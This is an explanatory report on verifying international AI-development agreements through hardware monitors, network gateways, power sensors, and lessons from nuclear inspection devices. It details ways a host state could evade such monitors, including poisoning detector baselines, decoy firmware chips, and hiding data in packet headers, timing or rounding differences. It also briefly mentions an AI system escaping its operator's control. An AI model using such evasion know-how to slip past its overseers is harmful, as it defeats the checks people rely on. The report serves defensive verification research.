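Baker and colleagues start from declarations. The host state reports, in confidence, every use of its AI chips above a certain scale, which they put at thousands of chips running for several months. Each declaration includes the training code, the data and the finished model. The verifying state then has four tasks:

- confirm that the declared work happened as described
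- confirm that this work follows the rules, for example by running safety tests on the model
- confirm that the known AI chips did no other large-scale work
- confirm that the host has no hidden AI chips

A device in a data centre can mainly help check that declarations are accurate and that the known chips did no undeclared work. Both checks are necessary, because a host that trained one permitted model and one forbidden model could declare the permitted one accurately and omit the other. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will exploit whichever task the verifying state performs worst, so verification as a whole is about as strong as its weakest task.

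Monitors on known chips can't reveal hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. As the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other checks do.

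### Evidence from inside the AI chip

Baker and colleagues describe three technical layers that collect evidence in different places. The on-chip layer uses security features in the AI chips themselves. With secure boot, a chip would run only approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each job that states which code and data produced which model. The chip could also keep a count of the certificates in storage that the host can't edit, so that the host couldn't delete one unnoticed.

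This layer gives the clearest view of the work, since the chip has direct access to the code, the data and the model. But the software that writes the certificates has to recognise a model even if the host disguises it, and researchers haven't solved that problem.

Chip security is a more serious difficulty. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and hardware root-of-trust technologies. If a flaw were in the hardware itself, replacing 4 million NVIDIA H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An on-chip monitor also comes from the same supplier as the chip it monitors, as does a TPCM built into a main processor.

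### Evidence from the network

A network tap is a separate device that copies data travelling between AI chips or servers. It can record the data and the small programs that the chips run. Engineers can add some kinds of tap to existing data centres, and they can design the tap for security without delaying the release of a new AI chip.

The best place for a tap is on the links between individual AI chips, but these are also the hardest to reach. They carry terabytes of data each second over proprietary connections, and the chips' links to their memory are often inside the same package. Links between servers carry closer to 100 gigabytes a second and have more open designs, but a tap there misses whatever the chips inside one server send to each other. Even at that rate, the traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap would have to keep a random sample or analyse the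 data as it passed.

The verifying state would then need to show that the recorded traffic came from the declared program and nothing else, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. Encryption makes this harder, because a tap can't read encrypted traffic unless the host shares the keys with a protected device. The gateway proposed by Cankaya and colleagues avoids part of the difficulty. It hashes and timestamps the traffic in and out of the data centre, and the host later has to show that its declared work matches that traffic.

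### Evidence from power and heat

Analog sensors measure physical effects of computation, such as power use, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. They don't need to read the host's data, which should make them easier to accept. They also bypass the host's software, so an altered operating system can't simply send them false readings.

Baker and colleagues propose that the verifying state would use these sensors to estimate the chips' total work and check that the declared jobs account for nearly all of it. Separately, a small computer cluster that both sides have secured would rerun random segments of the declared training to see whether it produces the declared results.

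A chip's power use doesn't translate simply into a number of operations. Depending on the job and how well the code is written, an AI chip may achieve from less than 1% to around 90% of its theoretical speed. A host could also pad its declarations with duplicate jobs or useless calculations to explain time that the chips spent on something else. Keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor on every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

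Recent experiments suggest that the sensors themselves can work very well. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The declared work was running a small language model for users, with some idle time. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of this work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. Kimpson then hid training in five ways, including alternating it with the declared work and running both at the same time.

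The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared work, after a median delay of three seconds. Detectors trained on examples of cheating have been less reliable against methods not in those examples. According to Kimpson, detection in a 2026 study by Rahman and Tajdari fell from 98% in ordinary conditions to 43% against one such method.

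Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That rate is excellent for one chip, but across 10,000 chips it would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The verifying state would therefore have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which is reasonable because a large training run would occupy many chips. In the experiment, nobody adjusted the hidden training to evade the detector and the operator had no physical access to the probe, whereas a host state would try to adjust the training and gain access to the probe.

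The recordings of declared work are a weak point because they come from the host's own chips. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed every window of one kind of hidden training and raised no alarm on the declared work. The detector still flagged undisguised training, so testing it with some didn't expose the fault. A TPCM that adopts a machine's current hash as its baseline value has a similar weakness. In both cases, the verifying state needs to supervise how the monitor's baseline is set.

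### How a FlexHEG would work

The proposal closest to a TPCM is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a security system that would stand in for a trusted third party between states. A small "guarantee processor" sits with one or more AI chips inside a sealed enclosure, checks what the chips are doing, and signs statements about it. For example, it could sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model.

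The guarantee processor is much simpler than the chip it watches, and its design would be public so that each state could examine it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say it needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers, and hardware for encryption and signatures. They would also like it to be fast enough to repeat a small share of the AI chip's calculations. For NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, they suggest about the capacity of one of its 192 main computing units.

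The strongest version places the guarantee processor's connection, which Petrie and Aarne call an "interlock", directly on the path that data and instructions take to the AI chip. Everything that enters the chip must pass through the interlock, so the guarantee processor doesn't have to rely on another component's record of what went in. The interlock can also encrypt outgoing data so that only chosen chips can read it, which lets the guarantee processor identify which chips are working together.

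For existing servers, Petrie and Aarne favour building the interlock into the network card that connects each server to the rest of the cluster. Manufacturers can replace this card without redesigning the AI chip. The card has access to the traffic that leaves the server. It may also be able to read the AI chip's memory directly, but the host could try to falsify those readings in transit.

The enclosure prevents the owner from bypassing these safeguards. If the guarantee processor only reports on past work, the enclosure just has to show signs of tampering that an inspector would later find. A promise about future work would require the enclosure to wipe the keys or disable the AI chip as soon as it detected an intrusion, because an owner who was ready to break the agreement openly wouldn't care about leaving evidence. The enclosure would also have to let out the heat of chips that use up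 to 1,200 watts each. Petrie and Aarne think a determined state could probably break the best enclosures available today, but they find it hard to estimate the cost per device.

### Counting operations across many chips

A large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips, so no single guarantee processor measures the total. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each processor keeps a table with a row for every chip that has contributed to its data, and it attaches this table when it sends data to another chip. The receiving processor adds any rows it lacks, and if both tables have a row for the same chip, it keeps the higher number.

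Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's operations, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. If each chip instead keeps a table with a separate row for every chip, A has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A table for a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

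The scheme assumes that each guarantee processor can count the operations on its own chip. The processor might do this using the chip's performance counters, the programs sent to the chip, or the chip's power use. Each method has weaknesses, so the arithmetic for combining the counts is more advanced than the methods for obtaining them.

### Changing the rules, and whether to enforce them

AI methods change quickly, so the guarantee processor would accept new rules signed by enough members of a fixed group, for example three out of five. If the group were only two rival states and both had to sign, either could block any change, including an urgent security fix.

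If the device only reports, its owner can decide when to install an update, because each report states which set of rules the device used. But if the device enforces rules, an owner could avoid a stricter rule by never installing it. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest licences that expire, perhaps every three months. The guarantee processor would stop the AI chip from working if the owner had no new licence or the software was older than the licence allows.

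Petrie and colleagues treat enforcement as optional. The device could only sign statements for the chip's owner to pass on, or it could stop a training run that exceeded a limit. If it only reported, the host would not have to fear that a rival could switch off its data centres by withholding a licence. Petrie and Aarne discuss a compromise in which the chip keeps a minimum level of performance that nobody can revoke. But if the version that provides this minimum had a security flaw, no one could repair it without the owner's cooperation.

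### How close these devices are to use

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they were to practical use. It put both statements signed by a FlexHEG and built-in counters of operations in the category "requires R&D", which Ansari defines as plausible but without a working prototype. Among the methods for verifying a state's claims, only physical inspection was ready. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures power at high resolution, but it measures from outside and lacks the interlock.

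H100 chips already have counters for operations, memory use and network traffic. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point but the least secure against cheating, because they were designed to find faults and the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop purpose-built mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Petrie and Aarne's goal of large-scale deployment by 2027 now looks unrealistic.

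Ansari also proposes the standard used in nuclear inspections, that tampering should leave detectable evidence, and argues against demanding a device that nobody can break. A state with a specialised laboratory could open and alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be extremely expensive. Tampering during manufacture is a greater danger because it could affect every device at once.

The sensors have advanced faster than the other parts of the proposed devices. In April 2026, Ansari knew of no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. By November, Kimpson had measured one for detection from supply current. The test used a single chip running a small model, so a trial on a full cluster would be the natural next step.

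### How a TPCM differs

The table compares a TPCM with the proposed devices. The entries for the proposals describe intended designs, which mostly have not been built yet.

| | TPCM | On-chip features | Network tap | Analog sensor | FlexHEG with interlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Beside or inside the main processor, often in the BMC | Inside the AI chip | On links between chips or servers | On power cables or near the chips | On the AI chip's data path, in a sealed enclosure |
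| Start order | Before the main processor | Before the AI chip's other software | Any time before the work begins | Any time before the work begins | Before data can reach the AI chip |
| Data seen | Firmware, system software and programs on the host | Code, data and models on the chip | Data and instructions in transit | Power, heat and emissions | Data and instructions entering the chip, and data leaving it |
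| Power to stop work | Yes, if the operator enables it | Possible | Not needed | None | Optional |
| Recipient of reports | Operator's trusted management centre | Verifying state, or a test system both sides trust | Verifying state, through protected equipment | Verifying state, after inspection on site | Owner, who can pass on signed statements |
| Resistance to the owner | Weak, since the owner controls the settings and baseline values | Depends on the chip's maker, with a mixed record | Depends on seals and inspections | Good against software, but the owner may corrupt the reference recordings | A central aim, but unproven against a state |

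The TPCM's most important technical limitation is its position, since it watches the main processor and not the AI chips. Petrie and Aarne considered putting a guarantee processor in a server's plug-in management module, which does the work of a BMC. They liked that operators can easily replace this module and that it already has data on the server's power use. But it is off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. A TPCM in the BMC would have the same problem.

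A TPCM could send a signed copy of its reports to another state. Securing it against its owner would be much harder, because a treaty monitor would have to limit the operator's power to change policies, approve new software and turn off measurement.

### Two training runs with identical hashes

Suppose an agreement forbids using more than 10^25 operations to train any model. The host's data centre has 10,000 AI chips, each with a theoretical speed of 10^15 operations a second. The chips achieve 40% of that speed, so together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second.

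The host could use the data centre for either of two training runs. The small run takes 10^24 operations, which is within the limit, and finishes in 2.9 days. The large run takes 10^26 operations, ten times the limit, and lasts 289 days. Both use the same approved firmware, bootloader, operating system and training program. The settings are also the same, because the program always stops after 10^24 operations and saves the model. For the large run, the host starts the program 100 times, continuing from the saved model each time.

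In both cases, the firmware, bootloader and operating system have the hashes *f*, *b* and *k*, and the training program's hash is also the same. A TPCM would correctly approve every launch, because the software is on the list.

Measuring how long the chips were busy helps the verifying state to tell the runs apart. Baker and colleagues give a formula for the time that a declared job can explain:

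chip-hours explained = declared operations / (theoretical operations per chip-hour × share of theoretical speed achieved)

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, in which it could theoretically perform 3.6 × 10^18 operations. At 40% of that rate, the small run's 10^24 operations take about 694,000 chip-hours, and the large run takes 69.4 million. If the host declares only the small run but meters record 69.4 million busy chip-hours, nearly 69 million are unaccounted for.

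The host might reply that its code was very inefficient. To stretch the small run over 289 days, the chips would have to work at 0.4% of their theoretical speed. Efficiency varies widely enough for this to be possible, so a count of busy hours doesn't prove that the large run took place. The verifying state could rule out this excuse by agreeing with the host in advance on a minimum efficiency for declared work. Power readings would also help, because a chip that was mostly waiting would probably draw less power than one training at full speed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation that a given power record allows, based on the fact that every operation uses energy.

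The host might instead say that the chips spent the other 286 days answering users' questions. Kimpson's method suits this case because training and answering questions produce different patterns of current. The verifying state could also ask for a random sample of the questions and answers and rerun them on a secured cluster.

The hardest excuse to disprove is that the host trained 100 separate small models, each within the limit, rather than one large model. The chips would do the same amount of work in the same number of hours, and the current would look much the same. The only difference is that in the large run, each launch continues from the model that the previous launch saved.

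A TPCM could hash the file that each launch loads and compare it with the hash of the file that the previous launch saved. A match would show that the second run continued the first. But a host could hide this by changing one unimportant number in the model, which would give the file an unrelated hash, so different hashes wouldn't show that the runs were separate.

The verifying state therefore needs evidence about where each model came from. In one check that Baker and colleagues discuss, every declared run has to start from random numbers that the host can't choose freely. A secured cluster then repeats the start of the run and some later parts. A run that started from a partly trained model would fail the check at the first step. The host could try to join the records of different runs, so the verifying state would also need a quick test for sudden changes throughout the record.

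A FlexHEG could also supply this evidence by storing the table of operations with the saved model. The total would then reach 2 × 10^24 after the second launch and pass the limit during the eleventh. If the host removed the table by exporting the model and bringing it back as ordinary data, the guarantee processor could require an auditor's explanation or impose a delay. Petrie and Aarne suggest a delay of about three months for large amounts of unexplained data. A host that used the full allowance of 10^25 operations each time would need ten runs to reach 10^26, with more than two years of waiting in total.

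### The parts of a TPCM that could still be useful

The hashes are still useful because much of the other evidence depends on the host's software. The job certificates in Baker and colleagues' on-chip layer require secure boot on both the AI chips and the main processors. A TPCM could provide it for the main processors if the verifying state had examined and agreed to the list of baseline values. The AI chips would still need their own protection.

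Engineers could also extend the TPCM's firmware check so that an AI server didn't start until its tap, sensors or guarantee processor had confirmed that they were working. This would prevent the host from running a job before the monitor was ready, and it would require much less control over the server than a licence that a foreign government could withhold. The check would work only if the host couldn't bypass the TPCM by rewiring the board.

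The BMC could also collect readings from other monitors and pass on their signed reports, but it should not be the only source of those readings, because the host controls the board around it.

The most difficult parts of the monitor would all be new, because a TPCM does not sit on the AI chip's data path, cannot count operations across a cluster, and has no enclosure designed to resist the machine's owner. Reusing it could save some work on startup and software checks, but would do little to shorten the years of development that Ansari expects for the rest.

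## How two rival states could trust the same monitor

Any monitor, whether adapted from a TPCM or built from scratch, would have to pass two checks. The host state would check that it is safe to admit (certification), and the verifying state would check that its reports are true (authentication). Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked for many years on equipment that could pass both, and their experience is the best evidence of how hard this is.

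### Why control by the host helps with only one check

MacArthur and colleagues at Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory, write that either check is fairly easy on its own. If the verifying state builds the monitor, it has good reason to believe the reports, but the host has to search a rival's device for anything that could leak secrets. Most inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) begin this way, with equipment the inspectors supply. If the host builds the monitor, it already knows what is inside, but the verifying state often gets only a very limited chance to examine a device whose maker might gain from a false report.

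The host keeps its advantage after installation because the monitor is in its building. The host can guard the monitor every day, while the verifying state depends on seals, cameras and visits. Each side therefore wants to be the last to inspect the monitor in private, but only one can be. The host wants to confirm that the inspectors added nothing, and the verifying state wants to confirm that the host changed nothing.

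The host may never let a monitor leave once it has handled secrets. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, notes that inspectors can't take a device away for testing after it has measured a sensitive item. The verifying state therefore has to finish its most thorough checks before the monitor goes into use, and then rely on seals to show that nobody has opened it.

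A TPCM in a Kunpeng server is an extreme case of host control because Chinese organisations supply its hardware, keys and algorithms. China could certify it easily, but a foreign state would have almost no existing basis for authenticating it.

The two checks conflict more over custody of the device than over its design. MacArthur and colleagues list nearly identical design principles for each. Both sides want a simple, modular, fully documented device with no unnecessary functions, and neither should accept a "black box" from the other. A BMC full of remote administration software would be a poor choice by these standards, whoever made it.

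MacArthur and colleagues assume that both states are committed to the agreement and will take turns as host, which discourages either from abusing the role. They leave aside the possibility that a state signs intending to break the agreement, which rivals in AI would have to consider from the beginning.

### A plutonium detector built by the host

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted to let inspectors confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapons programme without learning anything secret about the weapon. Their solution was an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that takes a detailed measurement but releases only an agreed yes-or-no result.

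*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the plan for a device called the AVNG. It would measure neutrons and gamma rays to determine whether plutonium was present, whether its mix of isotopes was typical of weapons, and whether its mass exceeded a threshold. Its computers would have no hard drives, and their software would be in memory that nobody could rewrite. If anyone tried to get into the system during a secret measurement, a "security watchdog" would cut its power and erase the data.

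The Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built the AVNG, and the United States paid for it (Smith and MacArthur, 2019, *AVNG*). Even in a joint project, the host supplies the equipment because any device inside its facilities has to meet their safety and security rules, whatever the treaty requires (Luke, 2010, *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*). The operator of an AI data centre could make a similar argument about fire safety, cooling and network security.

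VNIIEF demonstrated the AVNG to American observers over three days in June 2009. The observers had helped with the specifications and already knew the components, but the device was in a secure area and they had to sit in a conference room elsewhere. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, describes how the observers tried to establish that the device was working properly.

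The participants first needed samples with known contents. A Russian plant made reference pieces of plutonium, and a Russian institute measured them and sent the data to the United States for checking. The institute then sealed the containers, and the participants checked the seals during the demonstration. With these samples, the AVNG could run in an open mode that displayed the full measurements as well as the red and green lights used for secret items.

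The observers also needed to know that the video they watched each afternoon really showed that morning's work. They gave the Russians objects that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in the recording. They telephoned the operators and asked them to wave at the camera. They chose which sample came next, and once asked for a calibration with an empty container instead of the usual one holding radioactive sources. The results in the video were consistent with their choices.

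None of this would necessarily expose what Tolk calls a "hidden switch", a feature that makes a device work correctly in tests but give false results in real use. The AVNG's designers tried to prevent one by using two computers. The control computer received the signal that an item was secret but could not send any information to the measurement computer, which was supposed to do the same calculations every time. An AI monitor could likewise keep any sign of a test from the processor that computes the hashes.

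The separation helps but is incomplete. Langner and colleagues acknowledge that unclassified reference samples can't truly represent the secret items. A dishonest measurement computer might therefore recognise a test from the radiation itself. Thron and colleagues say that authenticating such a system generally gives many layers of partial assurance rather than absolute confidence. MacArthur and colleagues later judged that the project explored some problems of joint development but wasn't a true example of it.

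The United States had earlier shown Russian visitors a system of its own. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* records that the Russian delegation picked a sample for remeasurement and could examine the equipment up close after the operators shut it down. Both countries were willing to demonstrate equipment they had built, but neither demonstration required the visiting state to rely on the result for its security.

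### Faults and delays

An information barrier can also hide ordinary faults. Langner and colleagues report that two American prototypes had intermittent problems in secure mode that disappeared in open mode, when engineers could see diagnostic information. The engineers spent a long time finding the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, with a one-way connection to reassure inspectors that the host wasn't using the display to tamper with the device.

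An AI monitor that reported only "pass" or "fail" would have the same difficulty on a larger scale. If a fault produced a "fail", the verifying state might suspect cheating, and the host might be unable to prove its innocence without exposing the data the monitor was supposed to protect. The two states would need to agree on a procedure for faults before installing the first device.

Technical experts began work on the Trilateral Initiative's instruments in December 1997, more than eleven years before the AVNG demonstration. Luke blames some of the delay on staff turnover, and on budgets and policy decisions outside the engineers' control. Luke still concludes that adversaries can design a measuring system together, though it takes a great deal of work. If an AI monitor took eleven years to develop, the chips it was designed to monitor would probably be several generations old by the time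 it was ready.

### Britain and Norway build one together

In 2007, Britain and Norway began work on an information barrier that they would design together from the start. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes it as a cheap, portable, battery-powered device made from standard electronic parts. The device measures gamma rays and reports whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes is above an agreed threshold.

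The engineers wrote its software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly code, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Both versions did the same mathematics. Assembly code is much closer to the processor's instructions than Ada is. Ada is easier for a person to read, but a program called a compiler has to translate it into those instructions, so the inspector also has to consider whether the translation is faithful.

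The partners tested the device on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, with inspectors from the European agency Euratom present. They then improved the analysis and tested it in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. They still called it a research tool and expected several difficulties in real use. In particular, they found it elaborate and time-consuming to authenticate equipment to both sides' satisfaction and then keep track of it.

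In a 2010 exercise, Norwegians played inspectors at a British weapons site, where the hosts withheld building plans and details of the containers. Without these, the inspectors could not judge whether the host might fool the detector, so they failed to produce a suitable inspection plan. An inspector in a data centre who knew everything about a monitor but little about the wiring around it would have a similar problem.

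Britain and Norway are allies, so their project is better evidence about joint engineering than about rivalry. The project's reports distinguish trust, which concerns another state's intentions, from confidence in one's own ability to detect a change in that state's behaviour. Rival states with very little trust in each other may still reach an agreement if their confidence is high enough.

### Choosing devices at random

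MacArthur and colleagues propose a way around the dispute over which state gets the last private look at the monitor. The two states design the monitor together, and the host certifies several copies. The verifying state randomly chooses one copy for use and at least one other to take home, where it can dismantle it. The copy in use stays where the host can protect the host's secrets. The states store the remaining copies under joint seal as spares, test the chosen monitor together, and begin using it.

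The host can't tell in advance which copy will go to the foreign laboratory, so altering any of them is risky. For a large number of devices, the verifying state can calculate the risk. Let *f* be the fraction that the host has altered and *q* the probability that the laboratory recognises an altered device when it examines one. If it examines *n* devices, the chance of finding at least one alteration is about

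1 − (1 − fq)^n

Suppose the host has altered 5% of the monitors and the verifying state dismantles 59. If the laboratory recognises every alteration, *q* is 1, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. If it recognises only half of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.975^59, or about 78%. The state would have to dismantle 119 monitors to get back to 95%.

That calculation assumes that the examinations succeed or fail independently, but they could all fail for the same reason. If there is a 50% chance that the laboratory's microscopes can't detect this kind of alteration at all, its chance of success can't exceed 50%, however many devices it dismantles. With 59 devices, the chance would be about 48%.

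If the host has altered one device in 10,000, dismantling 59 gives only about a 0.6% chance of finding it. An agreement can reduce this danger by spreading the evidence across many monitors, so that altering a few gains the host very little.

Comparing devices with one another would not reveal a flaw that they all share. The two states might approve a design with a weakness that neither had noticed, or the supplier of a common part might have put the same back door in every device. Examining more devices would not help if inspectors could not recognise the flaw in the first one. The states would need to study the design itself, or use monitors with different designs and suppliers so that one flaw was unlikely to affect them all.

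Tolk recommends buying parts anonymously, so that a rival doesn't know which ones to alter, and preferably buying enough for the whole inspection programme from a single production batch. A single batch is easier to inspect, but a fault in it could affect every monitor.

Even a perfect laboratory result applies to the monitor in use only if the two copies stay identical. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues stress in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that random selection moves the authentication problem to another time and place without solving it. The verifying state has to track both copies from selection onward, and one may be deep inside the host's territory. They recommend building instruments from modules, which are easier to transport and cheaper to duplicate, but warn that very small modules are easy to lose track of.

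### Scanning chips and publishing designs

If both states had the complete design of a monitoring chip, they could search it for hidden functions and then check that the factory had built the chip to that design. Baker and colleagues list the second step as an open research problem. An inspector has to establish that an image of the chip's physical layout matches a description of its circuits in a hardware design language.

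A monitor may need only a simple chip made with older technology, which should make this comparison easier. The laboratories that designed the AVNG similarly assembled its custom electronics from standard modules, each with one clear function.

Engineers could also use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits they configure after it leaves the factory. Someone who altered the blank chip would have trouble predicting where the important circuits would later be. Cankaya and colleagues favour FPGAs partly for this reason, though they note that some parts, such as the connections, have fixed positions. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control* proposes using an FPGA for nuclear inspections. Both states would still have to check the configuration, because a host that could change it later could compromise the monitor without tampering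 at the factory.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also suggests inspecting chip factories continuously and recording every transfer along the supply chain. These measures would make it harder to substitute a chip between the factory and the data centre. Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several such safeguards.

### One monitor for each state

The two states could each install their own monitor instead of sharing one, so neither would have to trust the other's. On the example server, the host's TPCM and a module from the verifying state could both read the firmware from the flash chip while the processor was off. If the agreed firmware were present, both modules would compute *f*. If the results differed, the two states could read the flash chip again together.

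This arrangement makes authentication easier but certification harder, because a rival's device has direct access to the host's data. The host would need to block everything leaving the device except the agreed hash, and prevent the device from encoding secrets in the timing of its messages.

Both modules could also receive the same false evidence. If the host connected them to a decoy flash chip while the processor loaded its firmware from a different chip, both modules would report *f* and both would be wrong. A second monitor protects against false reports from the first, but inspectors still have to check the wiring.

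Langner and colleagues describe signal splitters that would let a nuclear facility and the IAEA use the same detector without altering its signal. They mainly wanted to save money on expensive equipment. For an AI monitor, the greater benefit would be that each state could process the same signal on hardware it trusted.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

The June 2026 proposal by Cankaya and colleagues applies this idea to a whole data centre. A host that secretly trained a forbidden model would usually want to get the model or its answers out of the building. The proposed gateway would sit on every data link between the AI cluster and the outside world and keep a fingerprint of all the traffic.

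The gateway has to stop two kinds of hidden message. The host might use the traffic to smuggle out results, and the verifying state's equipment might use its reports to smuggle out the host's secrets. Data travels in packets, each with a header containing addresses and other details, some of which the sender can choose freely. For example, a sender could use port number 5001 to mean "yes" and 5000 to mean "no". Each connection would then carry one hidden bit, and a thousand connections a second would carry about 10 megabytes a day.

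Outgoing traffic would go through the following steps:

1. The two states prepare shared random numbers. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway then combines them bit by bit. For example, 0110 and 1010 give 1100, with a 1 wherever they differ. The result is unpredictable as long as one of the states chose its number randomly.
2. A packet reaches the gateway, usually before the data centre has encrypted it for the outside world.
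3. A component called an active warden replaces the free choices in the header with the shared random numbers and sets unused space to zero. It keeps a table so that replies still reach the right place.
4. The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.
5. A processor that the verifying state trusts hashes the contents of a group of packets. Only the hash goes to the verifying state, over its own optical fibre.
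6. The host receives a copy of each hash and checks that it is correct. A device under the host's control also evens out the timing of the hashes, and the verifying state checks that this device hasn't changed them.
7. Later, the verifying state chooses some of the hashes. For each one, the host has to send the original data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work and checks that it gives the same hash.

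Passive optical splitters, which contain no processor, make the copies by dividing the light in a fibre between two paths. Other optical parts let light through in only one direction, so each state can observe the signal without interfering with the other's copy. Each state can therefore check the untrusted components with its own equipment.

The verifying state wouldn't have to check every hash. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if the host has misreported 0.1% of the records, checking 3,200 random hashes would have about a 96% chance of exposing it. The same arithmetic applies to finding altered monitors, but a rerun doesn't destroy anything, so large samples are much more practical.

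Hashes can leak information when the contents are easy to guess. AI companies often send answers to users one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model might have a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, so the verifying state could hash every possible one-token message and see which hash matches. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by hashing many packets together, for example 100 at a time.

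### What the gateway takes for granted

The proposal assumes that data can leave the cluster only through the gateway, so someone has to watch the building for hidden cables and radio transmitters, and perhaps for signals sent through power lines or changes in heat. The host owns the building and the computers, so it has many chances to create another route.

The host also has to store everything that the gateway hashes. For a cluster of 100,000 AI chips serving users at full speed, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would be at most 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The verifying state has to keep a separate store of hashes, which would be much smaller if the gateway hashed packets in larger groups.

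Reruns are a more serious difficulty because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, owing to small differences in how chips round numbers. If the facility tolerates those differences, the host can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate a leak of about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, the host could smuggle 40 megabits a second out of a cluster of 200,000 chips, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Recent software can make the answers exactly repeatable under fixed conditions, which could prevent most of this leakage if the host recorded those conditions accurately.

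A host could still leak data slowly by faking hardware failures and using the timing of each one as a signal. At normal failure rates, this would carry about a thousand bits a day, or roughly 125 characters of text. That is far too little to leak a model, but it could be enough for the result of a secret calculation. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want other monitors inside the cluster to detect undeclared work directly. They leave the problem of messages hidden in incoming data to later research.

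Under the proposal, the gateway doesn't need a processor that both states trust, but the facility that reruns the work needs its own safeguards. The facility handles the host's original data, so the host has to prevent leaks. The verifying state also has to be able to believe the facility's results. Cankaya and colleagues leave the design of the facility to other research.

Measured performance is still very limited. A simulation written in Python handled about 39 megabits a second, while one typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, more than 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built packet-cleaning equipment that works at that speed, so the gap may be due more to the simulation than to the idea. But nobody has yet tested the complete gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. This would test whether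 the parts work together.

Of the options for AI hardware, this one makes the best use of the nuclear experience, because it gives each state its own means of checking and doesn't depend on either side being the last to inspect a shared processor in private. It observes traffic instead of the server's firmware, so a TPCM could complement it but not replace it.

### Who may order a shutdown

The nuclear devices offer no precedent for giving a monitor control over the host's facility. The AVNG's watchdog could cut power only to the AVNG itself, to protect the host's secrets. If a monitor could switch off AI chips, a false alarm or a stolen key could stop an entire data centre.

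The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes mechanisms for an international Executive Council to disable chips remotely if it cannot verify compliance. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a chip might enforce such a decision. Many small circuits across the chip would each check a signed licence and block unauthorised use, so whoever held the signing key would control the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes FlexHEGs for international security. These would raise the same issue if they enforced rules as well as reporting on them.

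Requiring both states to approve a shutdown would prevent the verifying state from stopping the host's work on its own, whether in a crisis or as a form of pressure. It also fits Baker and colleagues' advice to involve several parties in any enforcement. But a host that had broken the agreement could veto its own punishment. Joint approval would then be useful mainly for emergencies that both states wanted to stop, such as an AI system that had escaped its operator's control.

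Requiring both states' signatures makes a shutdown harder to order, but it makes one easier to cause if the chips need regular licences and both states must sign each renewal. Either state can then stop the chips by not signing. Suppose each state has a 1% chance of having its key stolen in a given year, and the two thefts are independent. If a shutdown order needs both signatures, the chance that a thief can issue one is 0.01%. If each state instead has a 1% chance of failing to sign a renewal, because of an accident or a dispute, the chance that the chips stop is about 2%.

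| Rule | Verifying state wants to abuse its power | Host has broken the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying state can order a shutdown alone | It can stop the chips | It can stop the chips |
| Both must approve a shutdown | Host can refuse | Host can refuse |
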